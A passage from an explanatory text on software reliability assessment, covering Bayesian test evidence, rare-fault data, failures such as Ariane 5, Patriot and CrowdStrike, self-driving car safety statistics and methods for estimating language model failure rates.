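Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied conservative inference to another assumption, that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the chance that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if that chance equals the pfd. If it is 1, the program either passes every test or fails every test, so a long suite gives no more evidence than a single test.

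An invented example shows what this does to an assessor's confidence. The required pfd is 0.0001. The assessor gives a 60% chance that the program is good, with a pfd of 0.00005, and a 40% chance that it is bad, with a pfd of 0.001. The tests are probably independent, but there is a 5% chance that the program is bad and the whole suite is worth only one test. After a run of passes, the probability that the program is good is:

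| Passes without failure | Probability that the program is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

At first, the passes rule out a bad program with independent tests, so confidence rises. But even a good program should fail about once in 20,000 independent tests, so 100,000 passes in a row are hard to explain unless the tests can't reveal failures, and confidence falls. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for three more realistic priors, each with a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated in this way. They proved that the conservative confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Allowing for the possibility that failures tend to alternate with successes made practically no difference.

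If exactly one of the 50,000 tests in the example failed, the assessor could rule out the worthless suite, and the probability of a good program would rise from 50% to nearly 100%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some scenarios an assessor can justifiably be less confident after a clean run than after a run with some failures. They also found that testing is futile if the assessor starts without enough confidence, because even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence.

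The fall to zero depends on assuming that the program is certain to have a fault. If there is a 50% chance that the program is fault-free and a 5% chance that it is bad and the test suite is worthless, the probability that it is good levels off at about 91% as tests pass. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further, but checking that the oracle rejects results known to be wrong, or varying the test set-up, might.

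### Behaviours nobody has seen yet

Marcel Böhme, a researcher in software testing, treated testing as species discovery. The species are kinds of program behaviour, such as the different paths that inputs take through the code. This let him apply a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. For an ecologist catching butterflies, the formula estimates the chance that the next one belongs to a new species as the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of butterflies caught.

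The estimate works because each of $n+1$ random inputs is equally likely to have come last. The last input shows a new behaviour exactly when that behaviour occurs only once among all $n+1$, so the chance of a new behaviour is the expected number of behaviours that occur once, divided by $n+1$. If 10,000 random tests took 400 different paths and 30 of these paths were taken only once, the chance that the next test takes a new path is about 0.3%.

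A program can also fail while doing something the testers have already seen, so this *residual risk* is not a bound on all failures. In the toy system, readings of 200 and 328 both take the path that leaves the reactor running, which is right at 200 but wrong at 328. Once the tests have taken both paths several times, the estimated risk is zero, but the program still fails at 328. Defining behaviour more finely would help, but more behaviours would then have occurred only once, which raises the estimate. If every input counts as its own behaviour and the input space is huge, the estimate is close to 100%.

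With a good oracle and realistic tests, the rule of three often gives a better result than the residual risk. If all 10,000 tests passed, it would put the pfd below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, which is a tenth of the residual risk. The residual risk is more useful when the oracle is weak. Suppose the oracle detects only crashes, but engineers prove that the program is correct on all 400 observed paths. Then only inputs that take new paths can fail, and about 0.3% of inputs from the same source do so.

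The estimate requires the inputs to come from one fixed distribution, but many modern fuzzers are adaptive. They save inputs that reached new code and change those to make further inputs. Suppose a behaviour requires two changes to an input, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A fuzzer that always starts from the original input finds the behaviour about once in a million tries. An adaptive fuzzer that starts from a saved input with the first change finds it about once in 1,000. The earlier tests still count in the denominator, so the usual estimate can be far too low. A tester can stop the fuzzer from adapting and draw a fresh sample, but the result will apply only to that fuzzer's inputs, which may be very different from those in real use.

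### A simple second channel

Test results can be combined with knowledge of the system around the program. The Sizewell B reactor has two shutdown systems, and either can stop it. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim believably that it has no faults. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed such pairs. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. As with several versions of one program, engineers can't just multiply the two pfds. But they can multiply A's pfd, $p_A$, by the probability $p_B$ that B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault doesn't vary from demand to demand, so if both probabilities are known, a failure of A on one demand doesn't make a fault in B any more likely. Littlewood and Rushby then assume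 the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance that both fail is at most

$$p_A \times p_B$$

With $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, their product is 0.00001. Demonstrating that figure with 99% confidence by testing the pair as a whole would take about 460,000 demands without failure, 100 times as many as testing A alone.

In practice assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their doubts about them may go together. Suppose they think it equally likely that the engineers understood the reactor well, with $p_A = 0.0001$ and $p_B = 0.001$, or badly, with 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.000018, nearly twice the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ that something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both fail:

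$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

They suggest 0.00001 for $C$, in line with a limit British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. The total is then about 0.00002, half of it from $C$. If the second channel is better, with a $p_B$ of 0.001 as in the example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the total falls only to 0.000011.

The least well-supported number is $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby cite a suggestion that values between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for thoroughly verified software, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing it. If B fails even once in its final tests, the claim is invalid, and they would then replace the whole channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but practically never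 fails.

Adding channel B can also cause needless shutdowns, because either channel can shut the reactor down by mistake. Designers may try to avoid such false alarms by letting the complex part override the simple one, but then the simple part may not protect the system when the complex one fails. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was sending the right commands to the pumps, but a fault blocked them. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

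### Dependability cases

A dependability case combines such evidence into one argument. The National Research Council committee wanted it to begin with explicit claims about the physical world, each with its own target. A railway signal, for example, might be allowed to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million. The case must then show that the software meets its specification, and that the specification and stated facts about the environment together guarantee each claim.

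For a reactor with two channels, the claim might be that fewer than one demand in 50,000 goes unanswered. Random tests support the figure for channel A, and a proof and a simple design support the figure for channel B. The case also needs an argument that neither channel can interfere with the other, which is easiest to make if they run on separate processors with no shared memory. Experts on the reactor also have to confirm that the sensors report the core's real temperature. If the sensors are wrong, the test results and the proof provide little evidence that the core is safe.

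The committee thought that writing the assumptions down would reveal mistakes. Developers making a case for the Airbus at Warsaw would have had to state that the landing gears are always under compression when the aircraft is on the ground, and somebody might have noticed that this is false. Developers have to plan the case from the start, because assembling one for a finished system is rarely feasible. As a rule of thumb, the committee wanted reviewing a case to cost at most a tenth as much as building it, so that outsiders could check it in practice.

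Critics of safety cases object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has made this argument for years and wants engineers to look for ways the system could be dangerous instead. Her critics usually reply that a good safety case does both, but the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod weakens that reply. The aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

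A figure such as 0.00002 can add to the problem because it looks like a measurement even when half of it comes from a convention and another part from an expert's guess. Bishop and colleagues, who favour putting numbers on confidence, concede that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. They also found that standards rarely specify how confident an assessor must be. British nuclear rules require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software and the test programme. Such a team can find a bad proof or an unrealistic test, but it will miss a danger that it also assumes can't occur.

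## How tested systems have performed in use

Only use shows how often a system fails. One of the most detailed records of failures in use comes from IBM. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used products. He traced each failure to a fault and estimated how often that fault would affect a single customer.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

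Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarise Adams's data. These are averages over the nine products:

| Years between failures, for one customer | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
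| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The rarest third of the faults caused less than 1% of the failures, while the 1.4% of faults in the last two rows caused more than half. Across products as different as an operating system and a Cobol compiler, the share of faults in the rarest group varied only from 31% to 34%. (Littlewood (2005), in the talk *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, put the share of "5000-year" faults at more than 60%, which fits these figures only if the 1,580-year group is included.) IBM knew about such rare faults because so many customers ran the same software. With 5,000 installations, each 5,000-year fault causes a failure about once a year.

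To see what this means for testing, suppose that a program has 1,000 faults distributed as in the table. Testers run it exactly as a customer would and repair each fault perfectly after its first failure. On average, they would get these results:

| Years of testing | Faults repaired | Faults left | Failures a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 46 | 954 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 191 | 809 | 1.0 |
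| 1,000 | 551 | 449 | 0.2 |

Ten years of testing finds fewer than 5% of the faults but prevents 62% of the failures. After 1,000 years of testing, which would take one year on 1,000 machines, the program fails only about once in five years, although nearly half of its faults remain. Realistic testing can therefore make a program reliable without finding most of its faults, even when hundreds remain.

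A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years is tolerable in an office, but on an airliner its failure rate would be 23 times the whole allowance of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour. The real share of rare faults is probably even higher than in Adams's data, because he could only include faults that somebody had run into and reported.

Cobb and Mills used the data to argue for testing based on the operational profile. They calculated that the next repair from such testing would improve the mean time to failure 21 times as much as the next repair from coverage testing. The calculation assumes that coverage testing is equally likely to find any fault, rare or frequent, which is close to the least favorable assumption for coverage testing. The advantage also shrinks once testers have removed the few frequent faults. Cobb and Mills were promoting the Cleanroom method, which relies on operational-profile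 testing.

The data also give reason to ask whether rare faults are worth repairing. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) imagines a mature system in which users discover 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not cause another failure for 5,000 years. This suggests the system contains about half a million errors. At 100 repairs a year, reducing the error rate by 20% would take 1,000 years, even if no repair introduced a new error.

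Repairs often introduce new errors. The National Research Council committee cites a study that attributed 242 US medical-device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. Almost 80% of those recalls came from defects that programmers had introduced while changing the software. Adams concluded that, once a product had been in use long enough, a typical customer would do better to wait for a failure than to install every available repair. That is bad advice for a system exposed to attackers, who can trigger a fault every day that would otherwise cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

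### Three failures in untested conditions

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, the same size as the variable in the toy shutdown system. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to fit.

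Unlike the toy system, the software detected the overflow. Its specification then required the processor to shut down, on the assumption that any such error meant broken hardware and that the backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

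The function that failed on Ariane 5 had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature that let earlier Ariane rockets quickly resume an interrupted countdown. That feature had been useful once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 didn't need it. The developers seem to have kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

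The supplier never tested the units on Ariane 5's operational profile, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification. Engineers simulated complete flights of the new rocket, but with software in place of the real units. The Board found that feeding simulated Ariane 5 data to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault. In terms of Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the new flights belonged to a class with no tests, for which Ariane 4's record gave no bound.

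On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because its software had been running too long. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a small error in the tracking calculation grew for as long as the system was switched on, and by the time of the attack it had been on for more than 100 hours.

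The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary can't represent 0.1 exactly, and truncating it to fit a 24-bit register lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

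The Patriot had never faced a Scud before the Gulf War, and GAO found that nobody had expected it to run continuously for long periods. It would have lost track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running, so any number of four-hour tests would have passed. By the rule of three, 5,000 such tests would have put the chance of failure in a four-hour run below 0.0006 with 95% confidence, but would have given no bound for a 100-hour run. The tests had to include runs as long as those in real use, because the error accumulated while the system ran.

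Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier, and the US Army had written a fix, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have removed the accumulated error, but this safeguard works only if people know how often to restart and actually do it. In September 2004 an air traffic control centre near Los Angeles lost all voice contact with aircraft because a countdown timer in its software had reached zero. The National Research Council committee reports that the US aviation authority knew of the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but the centre had not complied. The backup failed within a minute of taking over. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times.

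On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Its product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack, using small files that the company regularly sends out to describe new ones. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, one type of file had 21 fields to compare with values from the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. In every test, and in the first four files sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. The new file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon read past the end of its list. This crashed Windows because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system.

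These tests covered the file type but not the values its last field could take. A checking program examined the new file before release, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so the oracle shared a mistake with the system it checked. CrowdStrike tested Falcon itself more thoroughly than the files, which it treated as data even though they could change what the program did. The company sent the new file to all customers at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later. If it had started with a few hundred computers, their crashes would have revealed the fault.

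### The record of aircraft software

The three disasters can't show how often tested software fails, because they were chosen for being disasters. Aviation gives better evidence, since accidents are investigated thoroughly and the fleet flies tens of millions of hours a year. The National Research Council committee found that people in aviation credit certification for the industry's excellent safety record, with software playing a part in only a handful of incidents. Littlewood's talk cites Martin Shooman's estimate of about $10^{-7}$ software-caused accidents per hour for each system.

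This rate is very low, but it is 100 times the usual requirement of $10^{-9}$, and nobody could have calculated it in advance. Even a perfect record would take a long time to support the required figure. Suppose that 5,000 aircraft carry the same system and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, by which time many will be close to retirement. If the system never fails in those 300 million hours, the 95% confidence bound is $10^{-8}$ failures an hour, which is ten times the requirement.

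Aircraft software can contain many faults despite this record. Littlewood mentions a UK Ministry of Defence study which estimated that the software on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, had 1.4 safety-critical faults and 23 other faults per 1,000 lines of code.

Some software faults have caused serious incidents but no accident. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur warned its pilot simultaneously that it was flying too fast and that it was close to stalling. One of its motion sensors had failed earlier, and the computer had recorded the failure. Because of a software flaw, the computer didn't check the sensor's status again after being switched off and on. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth. Accident counts leave out cases like this, in which the crew made up for a software fault.

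Even if aircraft software is as safe as it seems, its record can't show which part of the certification process made it so. The committee cites a study that compared software certified to Level A of DO-178B, which applies where a failure could be catastrophic, with software certified to Level B. The researchers found no discernible difference in the number of anomalies left in the code, many of them serious. The main difference between the levels is that Level A requires the MC/DC coverage described earlier. In a survey cited by the committee, 59% of respondents said MC/DC tests rarely revealed errors and 12% said they never did.

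The committee concluded that MC/DC, at least as developers had applied it to that software, doesn't significantly improve the chance of finding the serious defects that remain. This is stronger evidence against MC/DC than the experiment by Inozemtseva and Holmes, because the Level A software had reached the required coverage. But the researchers counted anomalies in the code, not failures in flight, and Adams's data show that the two can differ greatly.

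### Why software has worked better than expected

Hoare had spent much of his career developing ways to prove programs correct, but by 1996 he thought the predictions of disaster used to justify this research had been wrong. An analysis by Donald MacKenzie had attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors. Telephone exchanges ran tens of millions of lines of code with thousands of updates a year, and almost none of this software had been proved correct.

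Hoare's main explanation, which the National Research Council committee adopted, is that tests improve programmers and their methods. When a car factory finds a defective part, it repairs the part and also corrects the cause in the production line, which improves all the parts it makes afterwards. In software, programmers whose code repeatedly fails its tests move to easier work, and the most reliable code comes from teams that have survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines. Hoare also mentions some evidence that preparing thorough tests early can improve a product even when there is no time to run them.

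Hoare also explains why simply repairing each error works so well. Swatting the mosquitoes that bite you is a poor way to control mosquitoes, but it would work if one kind bit at once and the other hardly ever did. Adams's data are similar, except that the failure rates are spread over a range instead of falling into two groups. Hoare adds that people use even general-purpose programs very repetitively. In normal testing and operation, less than 20% of a large system's code ever runs. Early users therefore find most of the errors on the paths that later users will take.

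Engineers also compensate for errors they haven't found. They allocate more memory than a program should need and add checks for conditions that should be impossible. Some systems regularly run "software audits", which look for implausible table entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that audits increased the average time between crashes of one system from hours to months. Losing the occasional call to a reset is tolerable in a telephone exchange, but losing data this way would not be tolerable in air traffic control.

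Tested systems have a good record because their use is repetitive, and the three failures occurred when that use changed. The software had worked on Ariane 4, in short Patriot deployments and with wildcard files, then failed with a new trajectory, a longer run and a specific value, respectively. A long record without failures may therefore mean only that the use has not changed.

Hoare's idea that tests improve methods is harder to check. If it is right, an excellent team's next program should also be good, and a buyer could rely partly on the team's reputation. The National Research Council committee agreed that better methods can lead to better software but thought the connection too weak to count as evidence of dependability. A factory can judge its production line from a sample because it makes the same part thousands of times, whereas software developers rarely make the same thing twice.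 The committee warned that even an organisation with the best methods can produce seriously flawed software.

A single product's good reliability record can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the US Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. An error in a recent software update made the switches repeatedly crash one another for about nine hours.

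Better records might have settled some of these questions. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the industry had missed an important opportunity by not documenting which development methods led to reliable systems. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without comparisons of similar systems developed in different ways, the good record of aircraft software could be due to MC/DC, experienced teams, cautious changes from one model to the next, or pilots who deal with failures before they become accidents.

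### How many miles a self-driving car has to drive

For self-driving cars, there is a natural target, which is to be at least as safe as human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to show this. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the formula for failure-free tests gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

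A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to complete that distance. The number depends heavily on the outcome and on the claim:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show at least the human level | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
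| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

All figures are for 95% confidence. The test in the last column also gives a car that really is 20% better than humans an 80% chance of passing. It requires far more driving because testers have to distinguish two similar rates.

A car five times as safe as a human driver would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of passing a test that allowed none. After one death, the car would need a total of about 435 million miles to show the same thing. The tester also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into several vehicles that had stopped in traffic, including an empty driverless taxi, and one person died. That death would count if the test included every death in a crash involving a driverless car, but not if it included only deaths caused by the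 software. The figures for human drivers have to follow the same rule for the comparison to be fair.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives developers no credit for what they knew about a car before it went on the road. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues tried to include such knowledge in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, using conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose that the developers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and that an assessor judges from the design how likely they are to have succeeded. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor would need this much driving without a death:

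| Confidence in the design beforehand | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who is already 90% confident in the design needs only 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. But a death is very unlikely in a car that is supposed to be 100 times safer than a human driver, so a single one would raise the requirement to at least 496 million miles, more than the 435 million needed without any prior belief. It is also unclear what evidence could justify 90% confidence in a design before anyone has measured its safety.

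Developers change the software many times during such a test, so Zhao, Strigini and colleagues also applied reliability growth models to records of how often human safety drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of road tests. They checked their earlier predictions against what happened next and corrected them. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests. However, the models tracked takeovers rather than accidents, and a car that needs less help may still have rare faults that kill people.

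### Testing dangerous situations

Most miles are uneventful and provide little information about how a car handles emergencies. In *scenario-based testing*, testers put the car in selected situations, usually in a simulator. For example, to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases where a child runs out in front of it, a car has to complete 299 such tests without a failure. A simulator can run them in an afternoon. If a child runs out once in 10 million miles, cars on the road would have to drive about 3 billion miles to encounter as many cases.

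If the claim is true, this situation leads to less than one failure in a billion miles. Adding up such figures for all situations gives an estimate for driving as a whole, just as weighting test results by an operational profile does. The estimate depends on how often each situation occurs, how well the simulated children represent real ones, and whether the list of situations is complete.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, argues that testers have no agreed rule for when to stop, no accepted way to estimate the remaining risk, and no good way to calculate how differences between the simulator and the road affect a claim. In the paper's simple models, neither scenarios nor ordinary miles are always better for testing. As with debug testing, scenarios work well if testers can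 guess where the car is weak and badly if its most important faults are elsewhere.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how hard it is to list every situation that needs testing. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as an impact from the side and moved the car to the edge of the road, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. A test of a pedestrian crossing the road and another of pulling over after a collision could both have passed without revealing that the car could drag someone while pulling over.

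### What the driverless miles have shown

Waymo's taxis have driven far enough without a human driver for researchers to compare some outcomes directly with those of human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published an analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles through January of that year. They compared Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that injured somebody, fewer that set off an airbag, and fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death.

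The evidence was strongest for injuries at crossroads, where the taxis had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have had (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which the taxis were significantly worse than human drivers. Serious-injury crashes were 85% lower, but this figure was based on only two crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers.

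56.7 million miles were far too few to assess deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over that distance, and 1.4 over the 127 million driverless miles Waymo reported by September 2025. A large fleet can reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles much sooner than their 100 test cars could. With 2,500 taxis each driving 150 miles a day, it would take two years. But these taxis carry paying passengers, so the public will have been exposed to the risk by the time the test has measured it.

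Waymo's data come from its own cars and from crash reports required by US regulators, but many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. The researchers had to estimate how many go unreported, which makes the comparison of injuries less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. This matters less for serious crashes, which people usually report. An error in the estimate would also have to be very large to explain a difference of 96%.

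A system with a good average safety record can still perform poorly in rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. Nobody had been hurt, so these failures did not affect the injury figures. The record also averages results from many versions of the software, so it does not measure the safety of the latest one.

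The comparison covered ordinary streets but not motorways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. Crashes on motorways happen at much higher speeds, and motorways have no crossroads, where the taxis had their greatest advantage over human drivers. The 56.7 million miles therefore provide little evidence about how safe the taxis are on motorways.

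## Estimating how often an AI model will fail

Testing a language model is much quicker than testing a driverless car, because a developer can send it thousands of prompts without putting anyone at risk. But people also use these models far more often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

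Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from its real use. By the rule of three, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the model would have to pass about 3 billion tests. Even the 0.0003 figure relies on several assumptions that tests of language models often violate.

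### Outputs that vary between runs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer a prompt correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. If $r(x)$ is the share of runs on which it fails for prompt $x$, and $Q(x)$ is that prompt's share of real use, the pfd is

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)$$

The rule of three still works if each test uses a new prompt drawn from the operational profile and runs it once, with the same settings as in real use. Each test then fails with a probability equal to the pfd, because the model's random choice of words is one more source of chance, like the random choice of prompt. But one pass is weak evidence about that particular prompt. If a model fails on a prompt one time in ten and a developer tries a repair that changes nothing, the prompt still has a 90% chance of passing when it is rerun once.

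Repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent tests, so a tester who can do 10,000 runs and wants to estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) should use 10,000 different prompts.

### Families of related prompts

Testers often write a few templates and fill in different names, numbers or topics to get many prompts. The results are then correlated, because a model that fails on one prompt from a template is more likely to fail on the others. Statisticians measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if results from the same template are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ prompts from each template, $n$ tests are worth about

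$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates and $\rho$ is 0.2, they are worth about 480 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.6%.

A correlation of 0.2 could mean that the model never fails on most templates but fails on about a fifth of the prompts from a few bad ones. A hundred prompts from a bad template would almost certainly produce at least one failure, so a clean result shows that none of the 100 templates was bad. If the templates are a random sample of the kinds of prompt people use, fewer than 3% of templates are bad, with 95% confidence. Because the model fails on about a fifth of the prompts from bad templates, its overall failure rate is then below about 0.6%, which is the bound for the worst pattern of failures with that correlation. If the templates' failure rates followed a beta distribution,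 a common smooth model, the bound would be about 0.2%.

Adding more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. Doubling them to 20,000 would make the suite equivalent to about 490 independent tests instead of 480, and no number of prompts could raise that figure above 500. Spreading the original 10,000 prompts over 200 templates would raise it to about 930.

If a model passes every test in a suite, a tester can't measure the correlation between results, because they are all the same. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic report that recommends "clustered" standard errors, which allow for related questions. These are useful when a model fails fairly often, but if it never fails, the calculated error is zero however few templates the suite uses. The tester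 then has to estimate the correlation from earlier models' results, or from harder tests that the model sometimes failed.

### Graders that make mistakes

People can't easily read 10,000 answers, so testers often have another language model grade them. If the grader misses a random half of all failures, the bound doubles, as it does with any such oracle. In the example, the three assumptions give:

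| Assumptions | Independent tests the suite is worth | 95% bound on the pfd | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts, perfect grader | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100 templates, correlation 0.2 | 480 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| The same, and the grader misses half of all failures | 240 | 1.2% | 12 million |

Testers can estimate how many failures a grader misses by giving it answers they know to be bad. If it catches 100 out of 200, it probably catches between 43% and 57% of answers like these. But known bad answers may be easier to spot than the rest.

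The misses may not be random either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reports experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Similarly, a grader built on the model it grades could consistently accept a false statement that both learned in training.

Graders also reject good answers. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of them will flag about 100 in 10,000, while a pfd of 0.0003 would add about three real failures. The number of false alarms can easily vary by 20 in either direction, so subtracting the expected 100 doesn't give a reliable count of real failures. Somebody has to read the flagged answers, which is practical when there are about a hundred.

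### Models that keep changing

As with other software, these results apply only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues require developers to document every change to the model, its prompts, its tools or its workflow, and to retest whatever the change affects. An application can therefore need new tests even if its developer hasn't edited any code, for example when the company hosting the model replaces it.

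Rerunning an automatic test suite on the new version may be quick, but people still have to check the flagged answers. If the developers trained the new version on the prompts that the old one failed, passing those prompts is poor evidence of how it will do on others, so they need new prompts from the same operational profile.

### An operational profile for a language model

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt the usual definition of software reliability to language models. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes its next $n$ tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. A task can consist of several related prompts, but each task starts in a new session, so nothing carries over from the previous task.

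Their method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python and data-science Python, and groups those into domains, such as coding. It assumes that a model's success rates within a domain are related. Results in one subdomain therefore affect the estimate for its neighbours, most of all where there are few tests. The method treats separate domains, such as coding and law, as independent. The success rate for the whole model is the weighted sum

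$$p = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the success rate in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, $\Omega_{ij}$ is that subdomain's share of the domain's use, and $W_i$ is the domain's share of all use.

The "imprecise" part is the prior. An assessor who can't justify one particular prior uses a range of them and gets a range of results. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. With priors equivalent to having already seen one to three heads and one to three tails, the estimated chance of heads is between 0.29 and 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, apparently by mistake.) With 10,000 tosses, the range would practically disappear.

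Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, which newer ones have since overtaken, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no data on real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its size, which gave coding 15% of the total and reading 85%. The last column applies these weights to the success rates in the paper:

| Model | Basic Python | Data-science Python | Yes/no questions on a text | School reading tests | Weighted average |
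|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 49% | 90% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45% | 48% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
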